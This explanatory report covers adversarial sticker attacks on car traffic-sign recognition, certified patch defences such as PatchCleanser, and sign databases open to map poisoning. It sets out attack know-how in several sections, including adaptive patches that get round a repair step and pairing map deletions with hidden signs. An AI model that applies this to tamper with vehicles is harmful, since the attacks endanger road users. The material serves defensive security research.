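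The team also tested only at 5 mph in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, with no traffic, glare, rain or darkness. The effect of poor light is hard to predict, because it can make both the sign and the sticker less visible to the camera. The low speed probably made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road, because it gave the cars much longer to recognise each sign.

### The spatial memorization experiment

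A long approach protects a car only if the car stores its earlier detections of the sign. If it discards them within seconds, as an ordinary tracker does, a sticker that takes effect at close range could still remove the icon before the car reaches the sign.

Wang and colleagues revealed spatial memorization by hiding the stop sign a minute before they drove past its position. The camera had no sign to detect during the drive, so the icon could only have come from a stored record of the sign and its position. One of the four cars showed no such memory, so a tester cannot assume that every production car has it.

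Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization is one major reason most of the attacks failed, but a tester cannot tell from the display how much it contributed. Suppose one sticker never fools the camera and another fools it for nine-tenths of the approach. A car with this memory can end up displaying the correct icon in both cases, so a tester who sees only the display would record the same failure for both, even though the second sticker is much closer to working.

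### Success over a whole approach

Researchers usually report the share of frames in which an attack works, but Wang and colleagues use an example to show how misleading this can be. An attack that never works in the far half of the approach to a sign and always works in the near half has an average success rate of 50%. Against a car with spatial memorization, a hiding attack with this record always fails, because the car stores the real sign in the far half. An appearing attack with the same record always succeeds, because the car stores the false sign in the near half.

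The general calculation divides the approach into m segments. Each is as long as the distance the car travels in the shortest time it needs to store a sign. If the car moves at speed v and needs time t, the length is v × t. Let f₁ be the probability that the attack works in the first segment, f₂ the probability for the second, and so on. A hiding attack has to work in every segment, and if the segments are independent the probabilities multiply:

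P(hiding) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment, so its probability of success is:

P(appearing) = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If the attack has the same probability x of success in each of m segments, a hiding attack succeeds overall with probability xᵐ and an appearing attack with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. With x = 0.5 and m = 5, these probabilities are 3.1% and 96.9%. The usual measure would give 50% for both, off by about 47 percentage points in each case.

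| Success in each of five segments | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.001% | 41.0% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 99.999% |
| 99% | 95.1% | almost 100% |

A hiding attack needs a success rate of about 87% in each segment to succeed on half of all approaches, while an appearing attack needs only about 13%.

For given segment probabilities, hiding is never the easier of the two. An attack that works in every segment also works in at least one, so success in every segment cannot be more likely than success in at least one. This holds even if the segments are not independent.

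These percentages assume that results in different segments are independent, which is doubtful on a real road because the same sticker, camera and light are present throughout an approach. Suppose a sticker works in every segment when the sun is behind the car and in none otherwise, and the sun is behind the car on half of all approaches. The success rate in each segment is 50%, but hiding and appearing attacks both succeed on 50% of approaches, instead of the 3.1% and 96.9% predicted by the formulas. Real attacks probably fall between these two cases, so the formulas tend to underestimate the success of hiding attacks and overestimate that of appearing attacks.

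Wang and colleagues used the new measures to recalculate the results of earlier attacks. RP2's hiding attack had an average success rate of 56.8% by the usual measure, but only 6.6% over a whole approach to the sign. The attacker had full access to the model, so a failure to transfer can't explain the drop. For hiding attacks that had to transfer between academic models, the recalculated success rate was about 13%. This is much closer to the 6.67% found on production cars than the published average of 51.6% was.

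Changing the measure can also reverse a comparison between attacks. When one paper proposed both a hiding and an appearing attack, the usual measure could make the hiding attack look easier, even though it was much harder over a vehicle's whole approach to the sign. Some improvements in attack design also nearly disappeared. One that seemed to raise the success rate by more than 20% added only about 1% at the system level.

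The formulas also show why the 5 mph test speed matters. Suppose a car can recognise a clean sign from 50 metres and needs one second to store it. The approach takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph, or 22 one-second segments, but less than four seconds at 30 mph, or about four segments. A sticker that hides the sign with a probability of 90% in each segment would succeed on about 10% of approaches at 5 mph and 66% at 30 mph. These figures again assume independent segments, and motion blur could change the 90%. Still, a hiding attack that fails in a slow test could work at normal speed, so a manufacturer should repeat the test at the speeds its cars will drive.

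Neither formula fully covers a misclassification attack, which has to suppress the right reading and produce a wrong one. If the car reads "stop" from far away and "45 mph limit" from close up, the result depends on whether it keeps the first reading, uses the later one or stores both. Wang and colleagues' memory experiment used only one reading, so it does not show which rule a car follows. A manufacturer knows the rule in its software and can test it directly.

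### Appearing attacks on production cars

Wang and colleagues did not test appearing attacks on the four cars, so their evidence that these attacks are easier comes from the memory experiment and the formulas. In a UC Irvine statement (2025), Wang said that spatial memorization made spoofing a fake stop sign "much easier than we expected". The university also described the work as demonstrating "the low cost and ease" of sticker attacks. That is a strange summary of an experiment in which 28 of 30 combinations failed, although it fits appearing attacks better.

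Ma and colleagues later tested appearing attacks on two production cars from leading brands, using the logo-like pictures they had made with a text-to-image model. The pictures were meant to make one car detect a 5 km/h limit sign and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. The team placed the pictures directly ahead of the car or off to one side and drove past ten times in each arrangement, while a person in the back seat watched the displays. The false sign appeared in 97% of runs.

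This is what the formulas predict, but it does not prove that memory was the cause. Ma and colleagues used different cars and a newer kind of pattern, which had already transferred unusually well between detectors for reasons they say are still poorly understood. They also tested only two sign types, on a sunny afternoon. A fair comparison would use the same cars and the same method for both kinds of attack.

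A false reading also has to come early enough for the car to act on it. In a driving simulator test by Ma and colleagues, an older pixel-based pattern fooled the detector only from about 15 metres or closer, and the simulated car never stopped for it. Their own picture worked from up to 30 metres, and the car stopped in all ten runs. At 30 mph, a car covers 15 metres in about 1.1 seconds. If it detects a false stop sign this late, it might still show an icon on the display, but it may pass the spot before it can stop. A false speed limit does not have this problem, because it takes effect when the car passes the sign.

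Spatial memorization can also spoil a test if the car still has a sign stored from the previous run. If a tester drives past a clean stop sign, puts a hiding sticker on it and drives past again, the car may show the icon from memory, making it seem that the sticker failed. In a test of an appearing attack, a single false detection on the first run could produce ten apparent successes. Ma and colleagues avoided this by following a procedure from Wang and colleagues. After each run, they moved the car away from the site and made sure that its memory was clear before the next. A manufacturer that can read its camera software's internal records should also log the detections in every frame, because the display looks the same whether an attack nearly worked or had no effect.

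### What one reading can do

A hiding attack can fail if a car with spatial memorization reads the sign correctly just once, and an appearing attack on such a car can succeed after one false reading. The reading has to last long enough for the car to store it, and one second was enough in the memory experiment.

A manufacturer can make appearing attacks harder by requiring a longer or more consistent detection before the car stores a sign, because a false sign then has to fool the camera for longer. But the car also needs a longer clear view of a real sign, so hiding attacks become easier and the car is more likely to miss a genuine sign behind a passing truck. In the simple model, a longer storage time means fewer segments. With x = 0.5, going from five segments to two would lower the success rate of an appearing attack from 96.9% to 75% and raise that of a hiding attack from 3.1% to 25%.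 The success rate in each segment would change too, so these numbers only indicate the direction of the effect.

A check against outside information need not make this trade, because it can treat the two errors differently. If the camera misses a stop sign that the database lists, the car can slow down and look again. Spatial memorization should make this kind of mismatch fairly rare, at least when the sticker fails to fool the camera at any point in the approach. A mismatch is harder to resolve when the camera reports a sign that the database does not list, because it may be an appearing attack or a temporary sign.

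## Making the camera model harder to fool

If stickers rarely fooled the camera model, an outside check would have fewer mismatches to resolve. Researchers have tried three main defences: training the model on attacked images, finding and repairing the damage a patch does to the image, and masking parts of the image and comparing the model's answers. Only masking comes with a mathematical guarantee, and it applies under narrow conditions.

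### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the developer computes patches that fool the model, adds them to the training images and keeps the correct labels. The model then learns to read signs despite the patches. Because the model changes as it learns, the developer has to keep computing new patches throughout training.

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) tested adversarial training against patch attacks on 14,651 signs in real street photographs. The researchers added the patches digitally, matching each one to the angle and lighting of its sign. The attacker had full access to the model and used five photographs to compute one patch for each type of sign. The table gives the share of signs that three detectors missed or mislabelled after ordinary training and after adversarial training.

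| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3% → 3.1% | 18.5% → 21.0% | 14.1% → 9.4% |
| 10 by 10 inches | 15.4% → 3.8% | 33.7% → 22.5% | 32.0% → 1.8% |
| 10 by 20 inches | 22.4% → 6.1% | 42.7% → 27.1% | 35.4% → 1.2% |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches | 50.0% → 13.9% | 72.8% → 57.7% | 62.8% → 3.6% |

Faster R-CNN became much more reliable after retraining, but YOLOF still failed on more than half of the signs with the largest patches. A manufacturer therefore can't assume the method will work on its own detector. DINO's results look best, but oddly, the retrained model failed less often on patched signs than on clean ones. Hingun and colleagues suspect it had overfitted to some patches. It may partly have learned to treat a patch as a clue that a sign is present.

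The results also depend on the attacker's effort. In a simpler version of the test, with signs grouped into 11 shapes and sizes, the attack succeeded on 5.1% of signs against the retrained Faster R-CNN. The rate rose to 16.0% when the attacker computed a separate patch for every sign. The team called the overall robustness surprising and wanted more research before trusting it fully. They said retraining reduced detection performance on clean images by about 5 percentage points, although the clean results in the table show no consistent loss.

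Adversarial training may also generalise poorly to other kinds of attack. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) studied four attacks that use light instead of stickers: infrared spots, laser lines, shadows and projected graffiti. Models trained on one kind of attack did noticeably worse across all four than the paper's own method, which repairs the image. Models trained on all four were still 13.8 points behind that method.

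*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* describes LAMDA, a method that trains a classifier only on clean signs while pulling its internal representation of each image towards a written description of the sign. In the test with a stickered 35 mph sign, classifiers trained this way classified 12 of 16 photographs correctly, up from 6. On a much larger set of German signs with digital RP2 patches, accuracy rose by only 2 to 5 percentage points, and the classifiers still misread between 31% and 45% of the images.

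The same researchers tried nine simpler defences, and each lowered accuracy for at least one combination of classifier, attack and dataset. JPEG compression, for example, raised accuracy against RP2 patches by 8.7 points for one classifier and lowered it by 9.0 points for another. They did not test attackers who have access to the defended model, leaving that to future work.

### Repairing the image

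Cao and colleagues' method, SafeSign, repairs sign images before they reach the recognition model, which is left unchanged. A neural network combines several images of a sign into one repaired image. The team trained the network by adding computed noise to different blocks of clean signs, so they did not need examples of any particular attack. After repair, accuracy averaged 94.7% across three recognition models, an improvement of 54.8 percentage points. Six images per sign were enough, and repairing clean signs changed accuracy by less than 0.5 points on average.

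These figures are for attacks with light, and the damage from a sticker may be harder to repair. Light can fall differently on a sign from one image to the next, so one image may show what another has lost, but a sticker covers the same part of the sign in every image. If it hides the first digit of a speed limit, the network has to fill in that digit without any image that shows it. The team also chose the images in each group at random from signs of the same type, whereas a car would take them all while approaching one sign.

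### Attackers who know the defence

The attacks on SafeSign targeted only the recognition model. An attacker who knows about the repair step can include it in the calculation. In RP2's notation, leaving out the mask and the averaging, an attacker facing an undefended classifier looks for a pattern δ that lowers J(f(x + δ), y*). If a repair step r comes first, the attacker lowers J(f(r(x + δ)), y*) instead. The same method applies because r is also a neural network.

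*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that another team defeated two early patch defences, Digital Watermark and Local Gradient Smoothing, with attacks designed to get around them. Local Gradient Smoothing damps parts of the image where brightness changes sharply, because computed patches tend to look noisy. They look noisy mainly because the attacker had no reason to make them smooth, and an attacker who knows about the defence can search for a smoother patch.

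A developer has to choose a defence before the attacker designs the patch. Tests showing that the defence stops known attacks are little evidence that it will stop one designed to defeat it.

### How PatchCleanser works

Xiang and colleagues wanted PatchCleanser to provide a guarantee that covers every possible patch. They assumed that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works and can place one square patch, with any content, anywhere in the image. The defender needs to know only the patch's maximum size. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still ranked PatchCleanser as the state of the art among certified patch defences for classifiers that give each image one label.

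The method uses a set of blank squares, or masks, arranged so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. With a 5-pixel patch and a spacing of 5 pixels, the minimum width is 9 pixels, and a 32-by-32-pixel image needs 36 masks of that size, in six rows of six.

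Suppose a sticker makes the classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph limit. PatchCleanser proceeds as follows:

1. It applies each of the 36 masks in turn and records the answers. If they all agree, it returns that answer. Here most masks miss the sticker and give "45 mph limit", but one covers the sticker and gives "stop".
2. It goes back to each mask that gave a minority answer, leaves it in place and adds every mask in turn as a second one. With the sticker already covered, the answer should be "stop" every time. If so, PatchCleanser returns "stop".
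3. If a minority answer changes under any second mask, PatchCleanser discards it. If no minority answer survives, it returns the majority answer.

To certify an image, the developer takes a clean version with a known label and tries every pair of masks. With 36 masks, this takes 666 predictions, 630 with two different masks and 36 with the same mask used twice. If all are correct, no patch within the size limit can make PatchCleanser give a wrong answer for that image.

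The proof relies on the attacked and clean images being identical under any mask that covers the patch. A wrong answer can't be unanimous in the first round, because the mask that covers the patch gives the right one. A wrong minority answer can't survive the second round either, because one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the right answer. If the right answer is in the minority, it survives because every second mask leaves it unchanged, so PatchCleanser never falls back on a wrong majority.

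Certified accuracy, the share of test images that pass this check, is a lower limit on accuracy under attack. On 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Xiang and colleagues measured 77.2% accuracy under one attack and 69.9% under a stronger one. Certified accuracy was 63.6%, so an even stronger attack could lower accuracy further, but not below that.

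### Masks that hide the digits

Masking a small part of the picture may make a speed limit sign unrecognisable, because one mask can hide the digits, whereas a dog is usually still recognisable.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on German signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, using 36 masks and a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of the test images.

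The team traced the problem to the centre of the sign. In a smaller network, the error rate was about 3% with a single mask near the border and between 50% and 59% with the four central masks. None of the 651 speed limit images passed, because one wrong answer out of 666 is enough to fail an image.

The researchers then trained the classifier on masked signs. They covered every training image with two of PatchCleanser's masks, and half the time they placed one of them in the middle of the image. They did not change the defence itself, so its proof still holds.

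| ResNet-50, share of images read correctly | Ordinary training | Training on masked signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean signs, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Clean signs, with PatchCleanser | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Patched signs, no defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Patched signs, with PatchCleanser | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 4.8% | 60.0% |

PatchCleanser made the classifier slightly worse at reading patched signs after ordinary training, but better after masked training. The retrained classifier with PatchCleanser misread 6.3% of clean signs, however, compared with 0.8% for the ordinary classifier with no defence. Almost every sign a car passes is free of computed patches, so a manufacturer might reasonably reject this defence unless combining several frames removes most of the extra errors.

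The new training method is also less novel than the rise from 4.8% to 60.0% makes it seem. Xiang and colleagues had already trained their classifiers on images with random squares blanked out, which raised one network's certified accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 0.9% to 65.3%. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) is also about better training for PatchCleanser. Saxena and colleagues did not compare their method with a classifier trained on random squares, so it is unclear how much the defence's own masks add.

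The researchers used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and trained each model once. All the patches were digital, which matters more for the accuracy on patched signs than for the certified figure, because the certificate covers anything a patch of that size could contain. They don't report how many speed limit signs the retrained classifier certified, the number a manufacturer would most want to know.

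### What the certificate leaves out

If a sign 75 cm wide filled the image, a patch covering 2.4% of the image would be about 12 cm wide. McAfee's two-inch strip of tape would fit inside that patch, but the two bars in the LAMDA test, which covered about 19% of the sign, would not. A thin ring around the sign's edge would not fit either. PatchCleanser can handle several patches or other shapes by using more masks, but it then certifies fewer images. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified 63.2% of images against one patch covering 2% of the image, and 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each.

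PatchCleanser also protects only the classifier. If a hiding attack stops the detector from finding a sign, the classifier receives no image for PatchCleanser to mask. Xiang and Mittal proposed a separate certified defence, DetectorGuard, against hiding attacks on detectors.

Running time is another obstacle. On a 2021 research workstation, PatchCleanser with 36 masks took 672 milliseconds per image, compared with 17 for the undefended classifier. A car at 30 mph travels 9 metres in 672 milliseconds. Using four masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%. Faster chips, parallel processing or checking only some frames would all help.

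A car on the road also has no clean, labelled copy of the sign to certify. It could instead check whether the classifier gives the same answer under every pair of masks as it does on the unmasked image. But Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this check always fails if the clean image was certifiable and the patch has changed the classifier's answer, because covering the patch restores the correct answer. PatchCleanser may still return the right label, but the car has no way to verify that the guarantee applies.

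MRCert uses up to four masks at once to issue certificates for attacked images too. On ImageNet, it correctly labelled and certified 35.1% of the images that a patch had made the classifier misread. The patch covered only about 0.5% of the image, and Zhou and colleagues did not test road signs. On the road, a vehicle that also consults a sign database could give more weight to a certified camera reading when the camera and the database disagree.

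### Counterfeit and missing signs

All these methods are designed to recover the answer the model would have given without the patch, which does not help if the sign itself is false. Suppose someone bolts a well-made 50 km/h sign to a post in a street with a 30 km/h limit. A perfect recognition model should read it as 50, and PatchCleanser could certify that reading. Looking at the surroundings would not help either, because 50 km/h is a plausible limit for such a street.

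Removing a stop sign defeats the camera even more simply, because it leaves nothing to repair or unmask. Unless a painted stop line or other clue remains, the junction looks just like one that never had a sign.

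## Building a sign database and keeping it current

A sign database can expose some tampering that no improvement to the camera would catch, such as the theft of a stop sign. This works only if somebody recorded the sign before it disappeared and has kept the database up to date.

### Recording the sign or the rule behind it

A database can describe physical signs or the legal rules behind them. A sign entry might record a 30 mph sign at certain coordinates, facing northbound traffic. A rule entry would record a 30 mph limit between two junctions, in force from 1 March, but not where any sign stands.

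In Britain, authorities set speed limits, parking restrictions and one-way streets through traffic regulation orders, which are legal documents, usually on paper. The Department for Transport's *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025) describes the digital version, or D-TRO, as an extract of the order and not a legal document. An error in a D-TRO therefore doesn't change the legal speed limit.

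Road signs don't always match the rules in force. A built-up area may have a default speed limit but hardly any signs. A sign warning of a bend doesn't set a speed limit. A new limit can take effect before a crew has swapped the signs. If the crew moves a post 30 metres, the database entry for that sign is out of date, even though the rule hasn't changed.

A rule entry is usually more useful for speed limits because the vehicle can check any reading along the road against it. A sign entry is usually better for a stop sign because it shows which approach to the junction must stop.

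Rule entries also help against counterfeits, such as a false 50 km/h sign on a street with a 30 km/h limit. If survey vehicles drive past the false sign, they will probably add it to a database of physical signs as a real one, but it will still conflict with the authority's record of the limit.

### Where the entries can come from

| Source | Coverage | Delay | Likely errors | Who can change it |
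| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenStreetMap | Worldwide, but uneven in detail | Short once a volunteer notices the change | Missing details, mistakes, vandalism | Anyone with an account |
| Street-level image collections | Roads that contributors have photographed | Until someone photographs the road again | Wrong sign type or position | Contributors add images; people or software find the signs in them |
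| Commercial maps fed by vehicle fleets | Roads that the fleet uses | Depends on how often its vehicles pass | Mistakes that all its cameras share | The map company |
| Official digital rules | Authorities that publish, and rules they have digitised | Can be available before the change | A rule that differs from the posted sign | The authority and its software suppliers |

OpenStreetMap is a free world map that volunteers edit. They can attach a speed limit to a stretch of road, mark the position of a sign, or do both. According to *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014), contributors have agreed on standards for such details, but the project does not formally constrain what they enter.

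The same work reports that earlier comparisons with other maps found OpenStreetMap's roads generally complete. This is weak evidence that its speed limits are complete, because a road can be on the map with its limit left blank. Such comparisons can also check only the details that the other map records equally well.

Even a complete map can be wrong in several ways. *Assessment of OpenStreetMap Data* (2013) lists separate measures for the accuracy of an entry's position, content and date. A speed limit can be in the right place but have a wrong or outdated number. A manufacturer that wants to rely on any of these sources should drive a sample of roads and count how many signs have a correct entry, counting stop signs and speed limits separately.

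Image collections such as Mapillary hold street photographs from many contributors. People or software have to find each sign in the images and calculate its position before a vehicle can use the data. The photographs remain available afterwards, so a reviewer who doubts an entry can look at the sign in them and perhaps see a sticker on it.

Map companies have traditionally surveyed roads with vehicles that carry lidar. According to *Automatic Map Update Using Dashcam Videos* (Zhanabatyrova, Leite and Xiao, 2021), these sensors are so expensive that the survey fleet is limited to a few vehicles, far too few for the number of roads. Ordinary cars with cameras pass the same places much more often, but their cameras and positioning are less accurate.

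### Official rules in the European Union

The main EU law on official road data is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 2.2.2022 supplementing Directive 2010/40/EU* (2022), now known as Regulation 2022/670. It requires each member state to run a national access point, a single place where map companies and others can find the country's road data.

Since 1 January 2025, the regulation has covered every listed type of data on motorways and other main roads. On all other public roads, it covers only "crucial" data, which includes traffic regulations, restrictions and closures. It will cover the remaining data types on those roads from 1 January 2028.

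The regulation applies only to data that authorities already hold in machine-readable form. It doesn't require a town that keeps its speed limits on paper to digitise them. The Commission considered requiring this but concluded that it would exceed its powers under the directive then in force.

The European Parliament and Council agreed on a revision of that directive in 2023. Highways News' *EU sets out new traffic data rules* reports that the revision requires more data, such as speed limits, to be available digitally. According to EUbusiness, its annexes also cover roadworks and temporary traffic measures.

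Authorities can publish their rules in DATEX II, a general European standard for traffic information, or in TN-ITS, which is designed for sending road changes to map makers. With TN-ITS, a map company can apply a list of changes instead of comparing two complete copies of a country's road data.

Whichever format the authority uses, an update must at least identify the place, describe the change, give its date and time, and state whether it modifies, adds or deletes something. The date can be in the future, and authorities should send updates in advance where they can. A vehicle could then receive a new limit on Monday and start using it when it comes into force on Friday.

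The regulation requires updates within a timeframe "fitting to the reliable and effective use of the data" but sets no deadline in days. Data users must report errors without delay, and the data holder must correct them "in a timely manner". A manufacturer therefore can't derive a maximum delay from the law and has to measure each country's actual delay.

Work on the formats is also unfinished. DATEX II's *Traffic Management* page lists the data profiles for Regulation 2022/670 as still to be developed. Until they exist, two countries could describe the same restriction differently.

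### Digital traffic orders in Britain

The D-TRO service stores digital traffic orders from different authorities in one place and one format. Anyone can register and use the data for free, but only traffic authorities and their software suppliers can publish orders. The service entered its public test phase in October 2025 (Huseyin, 2025, *Digital TRO project enters ‘beta phase’*).

In late September 2026, authorities in England did not yet have to publish their traffic regulation orders digitally. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for the duty, but Parliament still had to approve the detailed regulations. In *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*, AppyWay expected a vote soon, after which councils would have about 12 weeks to comply. AppyWay sells software for publishing the orders, so it has an interest in making the deadline seem close. It also reports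 that the government has confirmed £37,000 for each highway authority in England to help with the cost.

According to AppyWay, the duty will apply to new orders, so a limit that a council set on paper in 1995 and hasn't changed since may remain outside the database. A vehicle can't treat a missing D-TRO as evidence that a road has no restriction, at least until councils have converted their old orders.

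### How vehicles find a change

Vehicles can find changes that nobody has reported. The process has four steps:

1. Software detects the signs in a video and names them.
2. It calculates each sign's position from the vehicle's own position and the sign's distance and direction.
3. It compares the result with the database. A sign without a matching entry may be new, and an entry without a matching sign may be stale.
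4. Further passes confirm or reject the change.

Zhanabatyrova and colleagues tested the first three steps with dashcam videos from a university campus and a residential area in Finland. They made the initial map using structure from motion, which matches visual features across many images to calculate the positions of the cameras and features. On later drives, a neural network used single images to estimate each sign's distance and direction.

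The initial map included 16 of the 20 signs on the campus and 8 of the 9 in the residential area. The median position error was 10.4 metres on the campus, which has few buildings or other features to match, and 3.6 metres in the residential area.

Because of these errors, the researchers treated a detected sign as matching an entry if the two had the same type and were less than 20 metres apart. This allows for an error of 10 metres in the map and 10 metres in the new detection. However, if two identical signs stand 15 metres apart and someone removes one, the system can match the remaining sign to the missing sign's entry and report no change.

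None of the campus signs had changed between the two surveys, but the system reported a new no-parking sign, a new T-junction sign and a missing yield sign. Three errors in 20 signs give the published accuracy of 85%, although the paper counts only 16 signs as correctly unchanged, which would give 80%. Two of the errors were useful because the no-parking and T-junction signs were real signs that the initial map had missed.

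In the residential area, the system correctly identified all four removed signs and all six unchanged ones. This was a very small test, and a system that is right 75% of the time would get all ten right in about 6% of such trials. Neither of the two trials included real additions or changed speed limits.

The system missed a roadworks sign that stood in the residential area during both surveys. Because it made the same mistake twice, the two surveys agreed and it correctly reported no change, even though the sign was missing from the database.

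### Real map changes in six cities

Roads rarely change, so researchers have struggled to collect enough changes for a proper test. For *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2021) searched thousands of hours of recordings from self-driving test vehicles in six US cities. They published 1,043 recordings, averaging 54 seconds each, and more than 200 contained a real difference between the road and the vehicle's map.

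Lambert and Hays provide a rare measurement of how often roads change, though their data covers lane markings and pedestrian crossings, not signs. They divided each city into squares 30 metres across and counted the squares that changed within five months. The rate was about 7 in 1,000 in Pittsburgh but 0.7 in 1,000 in Palo Alto, so a single national rate could be badly wrong for a particular city.

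About one in every 18,000 squares a test vehicle entered had changed. At 30 metres per square, that is roughly one every 540 km of driving.

The researchers trained neural networks to compare camera images with the map. They had too few examples of real changes to train on, so they made artificial ones by deleting crossings or altering lane lines in correct maps. Their best model scored 84% on artificial changes and 73% on real ones, compared with 50% for guessing. On the real test, it recognised 72% of changed scenes and 74% of unchanged ones.

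Those rates would produce far too many false alarms on the road. If the model made one judgement per square, it would wrongly flag about 4,700 unchanged squares for every changed square the vehicle entered. Lambert and Hays say that such a model is still far from accurate enough to use in a vehicle. Changes to signs may be easier to detect because signs are separate objects with standard designs, but a sign database faces the same problem of rare changes and frequent false alarms.

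*RTMap* (2025) uses the same dataset for a system that combines map updates from repeated drives and accounts for the uncertainty of each observation. It leaves distinguishing permanent changes from temporary obstructions to future work. *CleanMAP* (2025) uses confidence scores to choose which vehicles' data should enter the map, but it covers lanes, not signs.

### How many passes it takes

Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping*, simulated the confirmation step for signs on a real 1.2 km stretch of urban road with 33 signs. They varied the number of passing vehicles from 5 to 50. Each simulated camera missed about 10% of signs and correctly identified 95% of those it detected, rates the researchers consider typical.

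In their design, a vehicle normally uploads nothing if the road matches its map. When one vehicle reports a change, the server requests detections from every vehicle entering that area. It continues until the new map is good enough, then distributes the update.

The server must group detections of the same sign. This worked best when it first separated the detections by type and then grouped those that were close together. With 50 vehicles, this method recorded 29 of the 33 signs correctly, missed four and added two that did not exist. Grouping by position alone recorded only 21 correctly, because it merged different signs on the same post.

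The researchers measured the effect of fleet size with the F1 score, which combines the share of recorded signs that are real with the share of real signs that are recorded. The score rose from about 0.75 with five vehicles to about 0.95 with more than 25, and levelled off at around 30 vehicles. After that, more passes improved only the accuracy of the signs' recorded positions.

Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues also propose a single measure of map quality:

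GOSPA_M = √( MSE + (c²/2) × (missing signs + false signs) / correct signs )

Here MSE is the average squared position error of the correct signs, and c is the greatest distance at which a recorded sign counts as a match. The measure is convenient for comparing mapping methods, but it gives a missing stop sign the same weight as a false parking sign, so anyone judging a database for safety should look at the errors for each type of sign.

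The simulation also assumes that vehicles make recognition errors independently. Under that assumption, the probability that three vehicles all miss the same sign is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A parked van or an overgrown hedge can make many vehicles miss the same sign, so real fleets may need more passes, or passes on different days.

### The stale share

The share of stale entries depends on how often signs change and how long the database takes to catch up. If a fraction r of signs changes each year and the average delay is d days, then at any moment

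stale share ≈ r × d / 365

An entry is stale if its sign changed in the last d days. The table uses a change rate of 5% a year, which is illustrative rather than measured.

| Average delay | Stale share | Stale entries in a city with 10,000 signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 365 days | 5% | 500 |
| 73 days | 1% | 100 |
| 7.3 days | 0.1% | 10 |

With fleet data, the delay depends on traffic. If the server needs 30 passes and ten contributing vehicles use a road each day, it has enough data in three days. On a quiet street with one such vehicle every two days, it takes 60 days. At the same 5% change rate, the stale share would be 0.04% on the first road and 0.8% on the second, before adding the time for the first report and for processing.

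A database can record most changes quickly and still have a long average delay. Suppose it records nine out of ten changes within 7 days but misses the tenth until the next full survey a year later. The average delay is then about 43 days, and the stale share is 0.6%. Most of the stale entries come from the few changes that nobody noticed, so a supplier's median update time is a poor guide to the stale share.

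The formula also leaves out signs that were never in the database. In the fleet simulation, 4 of 33 signs (12%) were still missing after 50 passes. Finding the missing signs would improve such a database far more than reducing its delay from 73 days to 7.

### Recording temporary signs

Temporary signs need separate treatment because a database can be too slow to record them while they are in place. If a roadworks limit lasts 14 days and the update delay is 7.3 days, the entry is missing for about half of that time. With a delay of 73 days, the limit could appear in the database about two months after it has ended.

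Lambert and Hays report that temporary changes are far more frequent than permanent ones in cities. They excluded temporary changes from their labels and argued that vehicles should handle them with their own sensors. A vehicle that checks signs against a database therefore depends on its camera where a mismatch is most likely.

Zhanabatyrova and colleagues instead propose a separate layer for recent changes. A new sign enters this layer first and moves to the permanent map only after enough vehicles have seen it over enough days, though they do not specify either number. The permanent entry stays intact in the meantime, so the database can restore the normal speed limit as soon as a temporary sign disappears.

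Road authorities can help keep a sign database current because they know about planned roadworks in advance. Under the EU rules, an update on roadworks must include the period in which they apply, so the database can add and remove the entry on the right days. Service providers must also pass on temporary traffic measures that authorities publish at the national access point. But the regulation doesn't require authorities to plan such measures, and if a crew finishes late, its signs will still be standing after their entries have expired.

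Before the D-TRO plans, temporary speed limits and road closures in Britain were not updated automatically, according to TransportXtra's *Digital TROs will make data freely available to drivers, says DfT*. The D-TRO service should help with planned works, but it won't help with a burst water main, where the crew may put up signs before anyone has entered the data.

### Map poisoning

Map poisoning means deliberately putting false entries into a sign database. An attacker who deletes a stop sign from the database and also hides the real one from the camera can defeat the cross-check, because neither source then shows the sign.

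Open maps have a long history of vandalism. In August 2018, several apps that used maps from Mapbox showed New York City under an antisemitic name. The name came from an edit to OpenStreetMap, which Mapbox draws on. Volunteers had reversed the edit weeks earlier, but Mapbox had already copied it. Mapbox said that its software had flagged the edit but that a human reviewer had let it through by mistake.

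Other false edits are harder to notice. Players of Pokémon Go have added invented parks and footpaths to OpenStreetMap because the game used its data to decide where creatures appear. A false speed limit would also be hard to notice, because it would look plausible and few people would have a reason to check it.

OpenStreetMap keeps a history of every edit, so volunteers can see who made a change and reverse it. Companies that copy the data need to receive these reversals quickly, or a false entry can remain in vehicles long after volunteers have removed it from the original map.

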